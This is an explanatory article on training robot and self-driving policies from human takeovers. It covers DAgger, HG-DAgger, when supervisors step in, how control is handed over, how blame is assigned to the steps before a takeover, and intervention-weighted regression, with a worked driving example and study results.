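# Learning from human takeovers: how robots and driving policies are trained on the moments when a supervisor seizes control

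## What a takeover is and why policies are trained on it

Learning from takeovers is a method of training robots and self-driving cars. A person watches a partly trained machine, takes control when it nears trouble, corrects it and hands control back, and the record of the exchange becomes training data. For example, a car's software might steer well for several seconds on a two-lane road, then let the car drift towards the right-hand edge. The person watching steers it back to the middle of its lane and presses a button to let the software drive again. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, equipped a real car this way, with a second wheel and pedals for the human expert and a safety driver on board.

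A takeover, which most papers call an intervention, is a stretch of driving that a person controls. It starts at the takeover onset, the step at which the person seizes control, and the actions the person then takes are the correction. The person is the supervisor, although a simulated expert fills this role in some experiments. The policy being trained is the learner.

Researchers need to know how many takeovers training requires, since each one takes a person's time and usually their unbroken attention. They also need to know whether the policy learns where safe states end, because it could become good at steering back from the edge of the safe region and still drift there repeatedly. Counting takeovers can't show whether it has learned the boundary, because the count also falls when a supervisor holds back. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026),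 warns that fewer interventions may save money while withheld help undermines safety.

### States, actions and rewards

Control software works in short time steps. The state is everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as position, heading, speed and the other cars. The learner often receives only part of the state, such as a camera image. An action is a command, such as a steering angle. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish.

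A reward is a number attached to each step, for example high for progress and low for a crash. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most versions multiply each reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Many versions also train a critic, a function that estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the machine takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy.

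The usual reason for training a driving policy by imitation is that good driving is hard to define as a reward but easy for a human driver to demonstrate.

### Copying an expert, and how the errors grow

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. An expert does the task while a recorder stores each state and the action the expert took in it, and supervised learning then fits a policy to these pairs. At Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, Dean Pomerleau used this method to train a small neural network that mapped camera images to steering angles for a vehicle called NavLab. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses that work to explain how behaviour cloning fails. The network eventually steers a little differently from the human, which takes the car off the centre of the road. The camera image no longer resembles most of the training images, so the next error is more likely. That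 error takes the car nearer the edge, where there is even less training data.

This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches is called covariate shift. It does not arise in this form in ordinary supervised learning, because a wrong prediction about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how much a cloned policy's errors can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, and one error doesn't lead to others, it makes about Tε errors in an episode of T steps. But a first error may leave the car in unfamiliar states, where it can err at every remaining step. An error at the first step puts T steps at risk, an error at the second puts T − 1 at risk, and so on. Multiplying each count by ε and adding them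 up gives roughly εT²/2 errors. The theorem's upper bound is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the three figures are 0.1, about 5 and 10. Doubling the episode length quadruples the last two.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. The cloned controller kept falling off however many laps the human drove, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. Bagnell reports three to four failures per lap. In their second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The clone would end up pressed against the obstacle, where it had no example to copy.

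### DAgger

The remedy Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy comes from cloning the result.
2. The current policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert names the action they would have taken there.
3. These new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection yields the next policy. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

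The training data now come from the places where the learner goes. In the kart game, after 15 rounds with about one lap of new data each, the policy no longer fell off the track.

DAgger also has a better guarantee. Its extra cost compared with the expert is at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to the episode length T rather than its square. Here ε is the error rate on the states the learner visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the future cost if the expert drives from then on. The proof considers episodes in which the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Letting the learner drive one more step changes the cost only if the two would have acted differently at that step, which happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u. After T such extensions, the learner drives the whole episode, and the total added cost is at most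 uTε.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, and driving can strain all of them.

- Mistakes must be recoverable. If one bad action can ruin the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The kart game is forgiving here, because it puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.
- The learning rule must be "no-regret": averaged over the rounds, its loss has to approach that of the best single policy in hindsight. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for models such as linear predictors and kernel machines, although DAgger often works well without them.
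- Some policy within the learner's reach must have a low error on all the states collected, awkward recoveries included. Otherwise ε itself is large.
- There must be enough rounds, on the order of uT even with unlimited data in each. The promise then covers the best policy of the series, which need not be the last.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can also achieve linear error growth if it uses the logarithmic loss (a penalty for giving the expert's action a low probability), the expert is deterministic, one policy serves all time steps, and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. In that setting, no interactive method can improve on cloning without further assumptions about the policy class. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, seem to be harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*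 (2025) shows that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the system it controls is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that the analysis by Foster and colleagues is poorly suited to continuous control because it requires the learner to match the expert more closely than is feasible there. Yet when Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, the clone did not get worse with longer episodes.

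Quadratic growth is one of several possible outcomes, so the case for takeovers should not rely on it too heavily. A stronger reason, from the kart and Mario results, is that the expert acting alone never visits the states from which the learner has to recover. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* supports this, finding that expert data with good coverage avoids compounding error even in unstable systems.

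### Why people label badly from the passenger seat

DAgger relies on an expert that can give the right action for any state on request. A planning program can do this, but a person has more trouble because, in the usual version of DAgger, the car doesn't carry out the action the person gives. The person has to imagine how the car would have responded, and steering well depends on feeling that response.

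*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this on ten people. Each taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster, once by operating the arm and once by labelling the arm's own attempts afterwards. With 60 trajectories, policies trained on the demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and policies trained on the labels 40%. This was a pilot study on a single task, and neither teaching method involved takeovers. From a later analysis, Laskey and colleagues concluded that the participants had found it hard to give labels afterwards. The paper also ran a simulation with a flawless artificial supervisor in place of people. There, DAgger beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model, but the gap nearly disappeared when the learner was a deep decision tree. With an expressive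 learner, DAgger may therefore have less of an advantage to make up for the poorer labels.

In one variant of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the machine executes the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly and colleagues argue that a wheel that responds only some of the time feels sluggish, so drivers overcorrect and the labels record the overcorrection. They compare this to the oscillations that pilots can cause while trying to steady an aircraft.

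Collecting these labels is also dangerous, because someone has to let a half-trained policy drive into trouble so that the expert can label the trouble. That is tolerable in a racing game, but *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) identifies the expert's lack of full control as a safety risk on real robots. Much of the labelling is wasted on states that neither the expert nor a competent learner would ever enter.

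### The gate and the permitted set

A takeover replaces the coin toss with the supervisor's judgement. Kelly and colleagues write the arrangement as a gate g, which is 0 while the learner drives and 1 while the supervisor does:

executed action = g × (supervisor's action) + (1 − g) × (learner's action)

The gate g equals 1 when the state is outside the permitted set, the states the supervisor considers safe enough to leave to the learner. Because g is always 0 or 1, the formula never mixes the supervisor's action with the learner's. The supervisor has full control throughout the takeover and feels the car respond, so they make the correction by driving as they ordinarily would.

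The permitted set exists only in the supervisor's judgement, and the learner has to infer it from the record of g. Two supervisors would probably draw its border differently. Real takeovers also don't match the formula exactly, because people react late and tend to hold on to the wheel until the car is well settled. Some authors define the set over pairs of state and action. A car in the middle of its lane is in a good state, but if the learner is turning the wheel sharply to the right, the pair is bad, and a quick supervisor will step in before the state becomes bad too.

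The scheme above is human-gated, meaning that the supervisor decides when to take control. In robot-gated methods, the machine decides when to call for help. *BlenDAgger* (2026) has no gate and instead blends the human's corrections with the policy's actions. Human gating is still used. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies it in a project spanning 96 robots and stores a 0 or 1 with every frame to mark whether a human supplied the action.

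### Three signals in one takeover

The most obvious signal is the supervisor's actions. Each step of the correction pairs a state that tends to be missing from demonstrations with the action a competent person chose there, and a policy can copy these actions directly.

A second signal is when the supervisor stepped in. The timing shows that the learner's recent behavior was unacceptable, but not which step went wrong or what action would have prevented the problem.

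The third signal is the absence of a takeover. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats every stretch without a takeover as a judgement that the learner's driving was "good enough", even where the supervisor would have acted differently. This evidence is far more plentiful than the other two kinds, but it is weaker because a supervisor may not have stepped in only because they had not yet noticed a problem.

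Methods differ mainly in which of these signals they use, and many use only the first. Sirius, a system for deployed robots, uses takeovers both as corrections to copy and as evidence of how much the human trusted the robot, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026).

### One episode, step by step

We can compare the methods using a single invented episode. The car from the opening scene drives for ten seconds at ten steps per second, so the episode has 100 steps.

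| Steps | Time | In control | g | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0–6 s | learner | 0 | The car drives well, then drifts towards the edge |
| 61–80 | 6–8 s | supervisor | 1 | The supervisor steers back to the middle of the lane |
| 81–100 | 8–10 s | learner | 0 | The car reaches the end of the stretch: success |

The only takeover onset in the episode is step 61. The episode has 20 corrective actions and 80 steps on which the supervisor let the learner drive, so the intervention fraction, meaning the share of steps under the supervisor's control, is 20%. A supervisor who needs half a second to react had already seen the trouble at step 56, so the 0 labels on steps 56 to 60 do not mean that the supervisor approved of the learner's actions.

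Cloning all 100 recorded actions would be a mistake, because the policy would learn to copy its own drift as well as the supervisor's correction. DAgger in its usual form would require the supervisor to label all 100 steps without taking control. The learner would still be steering at step 61, so the car would leave the road even though the supervisor was supplying the correct wheel angles.

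## Running the takeovers: when to step in, how to hand over, which steps to blame

The supervisor in the running episode took over at step 61. Taking over at step 50, when the drift was barely visible, would have been safer, but the record would have contained less of the learner's mistake and no recovery from the edge. Waiting until a wheel touched the verge would have recorded more of the mistake but might have wrecked the car.

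### When to step in

Spencer and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in a simulation of a one-tenth-scale car. A simulated supervisor calculated a cost for each manoeuvre the learner chose. It took control when the cost rose above a threshold and gave it back when the cost fell below the threshold. The team tried five thresholds between −1 and 1 and compared the learners after 200 steps. At −1 the supervisor took over for small faults, while at 1 it allowed large ones.

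Learning was slower when the supervisor stepped in too readily or too rarely. The eager supervisor spent more steps in control and kept the learner out of the varied states, including mistakes, that would have taught it most. If an eager supervisor never hands back control, the method becomes behaviour cloning. The passive supervisor gave the learner neither corrections nor examples. With a supervisor between these extremes, the learner reached a lower error with less expert control.

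A human supervisor can't adopt the best threshold from this experiment, because the number only has meaning on that simulation's cost scale. Supervisors can try to be consistent, though, and Spencer and colleagues found that inconsistency hurts learning. In a racing game, they used a trained network as the supervisor, and it often gave very different scores to similar states. As a result, some bad states entered the data as good and some good ones as bad. The two methods that learned from takeovers improved quickly at first and then plateaued. For tests on a real car, the team told the human supervisor to step in as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering.

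Timing also determines how much of the supervisor's effort goes into things the learner can already do. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place. The researchers changed the object's pose, so the policy needed help with the grasp. A simulated expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the episode. For each takeover step, the researchers trained a separate copy of the policy on the recordings, using the same number of expert actions each time.

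The trained policy succeeded in 42% of tests after immediate takeovers and 78% after takeovers at step 80. An expert who takes over at the start uses part of the budget to open the drawer, which the policy could already do, so fewer of the recorded actions show the new grasp. If the expert takes over late, the robot has already gone wrong, and the recording may miss the beginning of the skill. When the same researchers had a real robot plug a cable into a board, an expert who took over late first had to realign the connector and retry.

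TimelyDAgger is robot-gated. The robot calls for help when the features inside its network differ too much from those it produces on successful demonstrations. After each takeover, the software checks whether the call came at a good time by looking at the expert's first few actions:

- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and the reversal is large enough, the call probably came too late. The software sets y = +1.
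- If there is no such reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the call probably came too early. The software sets y = −1.
- Otherwise y = 0.

The new threshold is the old one multiplied by exp(−βy), where β sets the size of the adjustment. A late call therefore lowers the threshold, so the next call comes sooner.

A human supervisor could apply the same check to their own recordings. In the running episode, the supervisor first steers left against a drift to the right. If that reversal exceeds the tolerance, the rule is to step in earlier next time. If the supervisor had taken over at step 30, while the car was driving well, they would have steered much as the learner did, and the rule would have been to wait.

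In simulation, TimelyDAgger gave the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. On one block-stacking task it reached 81%, against 29% for the simulated "human-gated" alternative. That alternative was late by design, because it followed a fixed rule that stepped in when the robot failed. An attentive person might have stepped in before the failure, so these results don't show that a robot times takeovers better than a person does.

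The researchers also propose a way to judge the timing of takeovers without retraining a policy. They calculate the share of expert actions that fall within the part of the task the policy can't do, leaving out actions that stray too far from a good reference recording. Across the four methods they compared, a higher share tended to go with a higher success rate (average rank correlation 0.72). Someone has to mark that part of the task in the reference recordings by hand, which is feasible when the experimenters caused the policy's weakness themselves but harder when nobody knows what the policy lacks.

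Learners that use reinforcement learning may need more room to fail. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms on eight tasks such as closing a bin and inserting a USB plug. They found that stepping in at every minor mistake made the policy too reliant on help, and wrote a procedure for their operators:

1. Complete the first three to five episodes entirely by hand.
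2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, at the point where the deviation first began.
4. After five failed episodes in a row, complete one whole episode by hand.

Under this procedure, the operator first lets the robot's bad actions run to their consequences and helps only once the robot has repeated an error. The reasoning is plausible for a learner with a critic, because the critic has to estimate the consequences of bad actions as well as good ones. But the researchers support it only with their own experience. They report no comparison of training with and without the procedure, and they concede that operators can't follow it strictly.

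The second step also assumes that failure does little harm. In the bin task, the software kept the robot's gripper within a box of about 21 by 22 by 19 centimetres, which limited the damage it could do when left to itself. Under the same instruction, the car in the running episode would go off the road. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious rule that would also suit a car: the operator takes over if the robot seems about to fail, break something or stray too far from the task to recover.

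### When people do step in

These rules describe what supervisors should do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded what eight people actually did while supervising a simulated robot arm. Each person trained the arm on three picking and assembly tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The supervisors were in control for about 40,000 of those steps, the same 20% as in the running episode.

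To judge each step, the researchers first trained a strong reference policy and a value function for every task. A value function is like a critic, but it rates a state rather than an action. The only reward came at success, so a state's value mainly reflected how many steps remained. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61.

People do not seem to take over in response to a single bad action, though many simulated supervisors do, including the one in the threshold experiment by Spencer and colleagues. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the learner's actions at takeovers looked almost no worse than its other actions. Takeovers instead followed steps over which the value had levelled off or fallen. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

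The researchers turned the finding into a rule for simulated supervisors. Let V be the value of a state and k a number of steps:

probability of a takeover = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

They chose k and δ by trying many combinations on the recordings, and based α and β on how often people stepped in. They then used k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. If the value falls from 0.60 to 0.44 over nine steps, the change of −0.16 is just below δ, so the probability of a takeover is about 60% rather than 38%. On the scale above, the robot has gone from about 51 steps away from success to about 82. The paper describes people as stepping in when progress stalls, but a robot crosses this threshold only by getting further from success, not by standing still.

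The rule predicts individual takeovers poorly, though better than the alternatives. On held-out recordings, it flagged 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of its flags were correct. A rule based on single bad actions flagged 45% of those steps, with 11% of its flags correct. Flagging steps at random, as often as people intervened, was correct about 8% of the time.

The progress rule did much better at ranking learning methods. Four people supervised the training of six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. When the progress rule replaced the people, the order was the same. The single-action rule favoured HG-DAgger, the copying method of Kelly and colleagues, more than real supervision did, so a researcher who relied on it could pick the wrong method. The threshold experiment also used a simulated supervisor. Its conclusion that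 both extremes are bad seems likely to carry over to people, but the best level in between may not.

The study has limits. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress. If the participants had been told to do so, the result partly reflects their instructions. All eight already knew how to operate robots remotely, and the arm always started from the same pose with the goal in the same place. The study did not test driving, which may differ because a supervisor watching a car drift worries about a crash, not slow progress. The value would fall in both cases, so the rule could still fit.

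The study also found that corrections were worse than demonstrations. For every human action, the researchers estimated how many more steps the task would take and divided this by the estimate for the best action in the same state. A score of 1 is perfect. If the best action leaves 10 steps and the person's leaves 30, the score is 3. Corrections averaged 3.16 and ordinary demonstrations 1.91. Of the takeovers, 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from success than before. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrected steps, depending on the participant.

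The measure itself may account for part of the gap. A task often has several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect that people and the trained policies sometimes used different ones. A reference policy that has only learned to grasp from the right may underrate a sound grasp from the left. The operator's skill matters too. When Zhao, Jin and colleagues had two operators push a T-shaped block into place, the practised one needed 99 steps on average and the unpractised one 125.

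### Handing control over

Some of the clumsiness in corrections comes from the handover. Giving drivers full control as soon as they take over avoids the sluggish wheel that Kelly and colleagues describe, but it can make a robot jump. The operator's hand is rarely in the same position as the robot's at that moment, so a robot that copies the operator's position will lurch towards it.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, solved this for a robot hand with 16 joints. The operator wears a glove that measures their fingers, and software translates the glove's readings into joint angles for the robot. At each takeover, the software shifts the zero point, which the authors call rebasing:

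command now = robot's joint angles at takeover + (glove's angles now − glove's angles at takeover)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one of the robot's finger joints is bent by 40° at takeover and the operator's glove reads 70°. Without rebasing, the first command would be 70° and the finger would jump by 30°. With rebasing, the first command is 40 + (70 − 70) = 40°, so the finger stays still. When the operator then bends their finger to 75°, the command becomes 45°.

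The formula's drawback is that the 30° gap remains throughout the takeover. If the operator bends their finger to 90°, the robot's joint only reaches 60°, so the operator has to judge the grip by watching the robot rather than by the position of their own hand. This seems acceptable for a robot hand that the operator can see, but it would be a bad idea for a car. If the learner was steering 5° to the right when the supervisor took over with a centred wheel, rebasing would make the car keep turning right whenever the supervisor held the wheel straight.

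Other equipment avoids the jump. Yin and colleagues control the robot's arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes in the direction the arm should move. The knob sends movements, not positions, so there is no position to match. Zhao, Jin and colleagues use an operator device whose joints follow the robot's in real time, so it is already in the right pose when the operator takes hold of it. In both systems, the operator signals a takeover with a foot pedal. In Yin and colleagues' system, the pedal also labels every step with a 0 or 1, which is the record of g in the running episode.

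Handovers are harder with humanoid robots because the operator has to match a whole body. *ROVE* (2026), a project by XPENG Robotics and several universities, uses two people. A supervisor watches for trouble and pauses the policy. A second person, wearing a motion-capture suit and a headset, looks through the robot's cameras and matches its body and hand pose as closely as they can. The supervisor then switches control over, and a filter smooths any remaining mismatch. The researchers cut the pause out of the recording. Pausing works for a robot that can stand still while it waits, which a car at speed can't do.

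Even skilled operators did not recover smoothly after this procedure. They hesitated, pulled the robot's hand back or took time to get used to its position, which the researchers call the adaptation stage. A policy trained to copy everything the operators did during takeovers, including these movements, often hesitated too, and it performed worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

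The supervisor also has to decide when to give control back. Iavorskaia and colleagues told operators to let go once the robot was in a state it could recover from, and Yin and colleagues told theirs to let go once they had averted the danger. In *ROVE* and TimelyDAgger, the expert finishes the task instead. This provides a complete example of success, but it takes more of the expert's time and doesn't show whether the learner could have finished the task itself. In the running episode, the supervisor let go at step 80, with the car in the middle of its lane, and the learner drove steps 81 to 100 on its own. If the supervisor had let go at step 70, with the car still near the edge, they might have had to take over again.

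### Which steps to blame

In the running episode, the supervisor had seen the trouble by step 56, and the steering error that caused the drift came even earlier. If people respond to a loss of progress over several steps, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, there may be no single faulty step. A method that learns from the timing of takeovers therefore needs a blame window, which is the set of steps before the onset that it counts as bad.

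Spencer and colleagues label the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and everything earlier as good enough. They chose 15 mainly because the controller on their small car plans that many steps ahead, about three metres of driving, and they observed that the car usually headed toward a bad state over that distance before reaching it. Reaction time was a minor reason. They say a badly chosen window gradually reduces the method's performance to roughly that of copying the corrections alone. Their method can also label the first part of a correction as bad, because the car is still somewhere it should not be when the supervisor takes over. They set the length of this part to zero for a skilled supervisor who recovers quickly.

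Iavorskaia and colleagues use a much shorter window and let the blame fade. They train by reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty from the reward of the three steps before a takeover:

penalty i steps before the last one = 0.05 × 0.6^i, for i = 0, 1, 2

The fading reflects greater doubt about whether earlier steps contributed to the takeover. The penalty applies only to the first two takeovers of an episode, so an episode can lose at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Without this cap, the penalties for a learner that needed constant help might outweigh the reward for the task.

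The two rules divide the running episode as follows.

| Steps | In control | Spencer and colleagues | Iavorskaia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | learner | good enough | no penalty |
| 46–57 | learner | bad | no penalty |
| 58 | learner | bad | −0.018 |
| 59 | learner | bad | −0.030 |
| 60 | learner | bad | −0.050 |
| 61–80 | supervisor | correction to copy | correction to copy, no penalty |
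| 81–100 | learner | good enough | no penalty |

If the bad steering began at step 50, the 15-step window covers all of it but also penalises steps 46 to 49, when the learner was driving well. The three-step window penalises no good driving, but it misses steps 50 to 57. It falls entirely within the supervisor's reaction time, so it covers only steps taken after the supervisor had seen the trouble. The robot used by Iavorskaia and colleagues runs at seven steps per second, so three steps last 0.43 seconds, still less than the half-second delay assumed for the running episode.

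The short window can still discourage earlier mistakes, because a critic also counts later penalties against earlier actions. If an action at step 50 leads to the takeover, the penalties at steps 58 to 60 count against it. They total 0.098, or about 0.074 when discounted back to step 50 with the factor of 0.97 that Iavorskaia and colleagues use. The cost function of Spencer and colleagues doesn't add up future rewards, so a label affects only the labelled steps and others that resemble them. Their window therefore has to reach back to the fault. A sensible window length depends on the learning rule as well as the supervisor's reaction time.

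The penalty appears to help. On an easy task, inserting a peg into a hole, the full method of Iavorskaia and colleagues reached 100% success after eight minutes of training. Without the penalty, the policy reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Removing the term that copies the corrections cut success to 20%, so the penalty mattered less than that term here. The researchers made these comparisons only on this task and did not report results for other window lengths.

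Some methods handle the uncertain steps differently. Iavorskaia and colleagues explain that Sirius, the system for deployed robots, marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover and leaves them out when it copies the recorded actions. This keeps the learner from imitating its own mistakes, but doesn't teach it that they were mistakes. PACT uses a model of task progress, trained on demonstrations, to find the stretch where the robot went wrong, so the number of steps isn't fixed. This fits the finding that people react to lost progress. Spencer and colleagues mention an earlier approach that allows for slow reactions by building the learner's policy around intermediate goals. Yin and colleagues train a model to predict whether a takeover will come at the next step, without assigning blame to past steps.

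*ROVE* also treats the first steps after a takeover as bad if the operator hesitates, even though a person is in control. Its critic learns from a reward of −1 per step and 0 at success, with a single penalty of −500 for the failure that made the takeover necessary. *ROVE* places this penalty at the end of this adaptation stage rather than at the takeover's onset.

The running episode shows why the penalty's position matters. Suppose the supervisor fumbles from step 61 to step 65 before the car begins to recover. *ROVE* adds up rewards without discounting. If the penalty falls at step 61, the sum from step 62 to the end leaves it out and is −38, from the 38 steps at −1 that remain before success, so the fumbling looks like the start of a good recovery. If the penalty falls at step 65, the sum is −537, and the critic learns a low value for step 62, which was still part of the trouble. The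 training method in *ROVE* makes an early penalty riskier still, because it deliberately gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data, including those that only look better because of a misplaced label.

The researchers tested the position on a humanoid that had to erase marks from a whiteboard, with 20 trials per policy. They also varied the critic's horizon, the number of recorded steps whose rewards it sums before adding its own estimate of the remaining reward.

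| Horizon | Position of the penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps (default) | end of adaptation | 80% |
| 50 steps | end of adaptation | 65% |
| 50 steps | takeover onset | 50% |

The drop from 80% to 50% combines two changes. Moving the penalty to the onset accounts only for the difference between the last two rows (13 successes against 10). Chance could easily produce a gap of three trials, and the researchers did not test the onset position with the default horizon. The argument for the later position is stronger than this evidence. A slightly late boundary loses a few good recovery steps, while one that is too early treats hesitation as skilled behavior. *ROVE* therefore recommends erring late, and doesn't claim that the boundary needs precise tuning.

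## Training by copying the corrections

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to copy what the supervisor did and leave aside the question of which earlier steps to blame. HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, works this way. Kelly and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The expert drives, and behaviour cloning on the recording produces a first policy.
2. The current policy drives while the supervisor watches. When the car leaves the permitted set, the supervisor takes over and steers it back.
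3. For each step of the takeover, the software stores what the learner's sensors received and what the supervisor did. It stores no training examples from the steps the learner drove.
4. The new examples join the starting demonstrations and all earlier corrections. Training on the whole collection produces the next policy, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Training starts from a cloned policy because an untrained one would enter states that no competent driver reaches, and the supervisor would spend effort correcting mistakes that would soon disappear anyway. The software also logs the policy's uncertainty at the start of each takeover, which is later used to estimate the boundary of the permitted set.

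HG-DAgger keeps the 20 correction steps from the running episode and discards the other 80. The discarded steps include the drift but also much competent driving, so the policy has to learn ordinary lane keeping from the starting demonstrations.

### The driving tests

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a one-way, two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The learner had to weave between them by setting its steering angle and speed. It had no camera and received seven numbers, such as its speed, its heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

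HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 steps of expert driving. Each method then had five more rounds of about 2,000 expert-labelled steps, except that HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because the policy rarely needed help by then. Under DAgger's coin toss, described earlier, the expert controlled 85% of the steps in the first round. This share was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, falling to about 44% in the fifth.

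In simulation, Kelly and colleagues tested every intermediate policy on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the wheel felt more sluggish as the expert's share of control shrank, and that this made the labels worse. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they did not measure label quality.

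The comparison gave each method the same number of labels, but collecting them takes different amounts of a person's time. DAgger gets a label from every step, while HG-DAgger gets one only during takeovers. If supervisors were in control 20% of the time, as in the running episode, they would have to supervise 10,000 steps to produce 2,000 labels.

In the real-car test, the researchers simulated the obstacles and showed them to the expert. Each trained policy drove five obstacle layouts.

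| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |

The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was also about 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was, by a standard distance measure. Kelly and colleagues caution that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of these results, but they think the results justify further testing of the method on real cars.

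The caution is justified because the reported rates imply that the DAgger and cloning policies each drove only about a kilometre, and a difference of one collision over that distance could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the six road departures. If cloning and HG-DAgger were equally likely to leave the road, and each departure were independent, cloning would account for all six only once in 64 times. Departures at the same obstacle may not be independent, though. The car test therefore gives some evidence that HG-DAgger is better than cloning, but very little that it is better than DAgger, for which the main evidence is the simulation.

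### Keeping the learner's steps

A car can stay in its lane with many slightly different steering angles, but a robot arm pushing a pod into a coffee machine has much less room for error. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that discarding the learner's steps causes trouble in tasks that require this precision. A new policy trained only on the corrections may behave quite differently from the old one and make new mistakes that the supervisor has not corrected.

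Intervention Weighted Regression trains on all the data but gives the corrections more weight. The software stores corrections in one dataset and the remaining steps in another, and draws equal numbers from both whenever it updates the policy. Training on the learner's own steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the situations where the corrections apply.

Mandlekar and colleagues justify this with a derivation in which the supervisor and the training software take turns at a single optimisation problem. On their turn, the supervisor shapes the recorded episodes to make this quantity as large as possible:

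average log reward of the episodes − divergence of the episodes from what the current policy would do

Taking over only where necessary serves both terms, since it rescues the task and leaves the rest of the episode to the policy. The software then trains the next policy on the recordings by cloning. The derivation justifies including the learner's steps in the data but doesn't determine their weight. The researchers gave the learner's and supervisor's steps equal shares of the weight because that worked well across their datasets.

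They tested the method on two simulated tasks: threading a rod through a ring, and putting a pod into a coffee machine and closing the lid. Operators watched a video stream in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of takeovers. A round ended when there were about a third as many correction steps as steps in the starting demonstrations. For comparison, the operators also recorded additional complete demonstrations containing as many steps as the corrections.

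| Training after the first 30 demonstrations | Threading (1 operator) | Coffee machine (3 operators) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7% | not reported |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger did no better than additional demonstrations on threading, and its lead on the coffee task was smaller than the variation between runs. Takeovers gave little advantage here unless the training also used the learner's steps and balanced them against the corrections.

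The researchers then trained each method on the threading data that the other methods had collected, which separates the effect of the learning rule from the effect of the data. On the same data, keeping the learner's steps at equal weight raised success by 3 to 5 percentage points over discarding them. Balancing the two datasets added another 1 to 10 points. The smaller gains are within the noise, but all six comparisons showed an improvement.

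In another test, one operator collected all the corrections in a single round, with the starting policy in control, instead of retraining the policy between rounds. This made no significant difference on the threading task, but success was about 7 points lower on the coffee task, which has more places to go wrong. All these figures come from the best of several saved versions of each policy, so they probably overstate every method's performance.

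### Dropping the steps before a takeover

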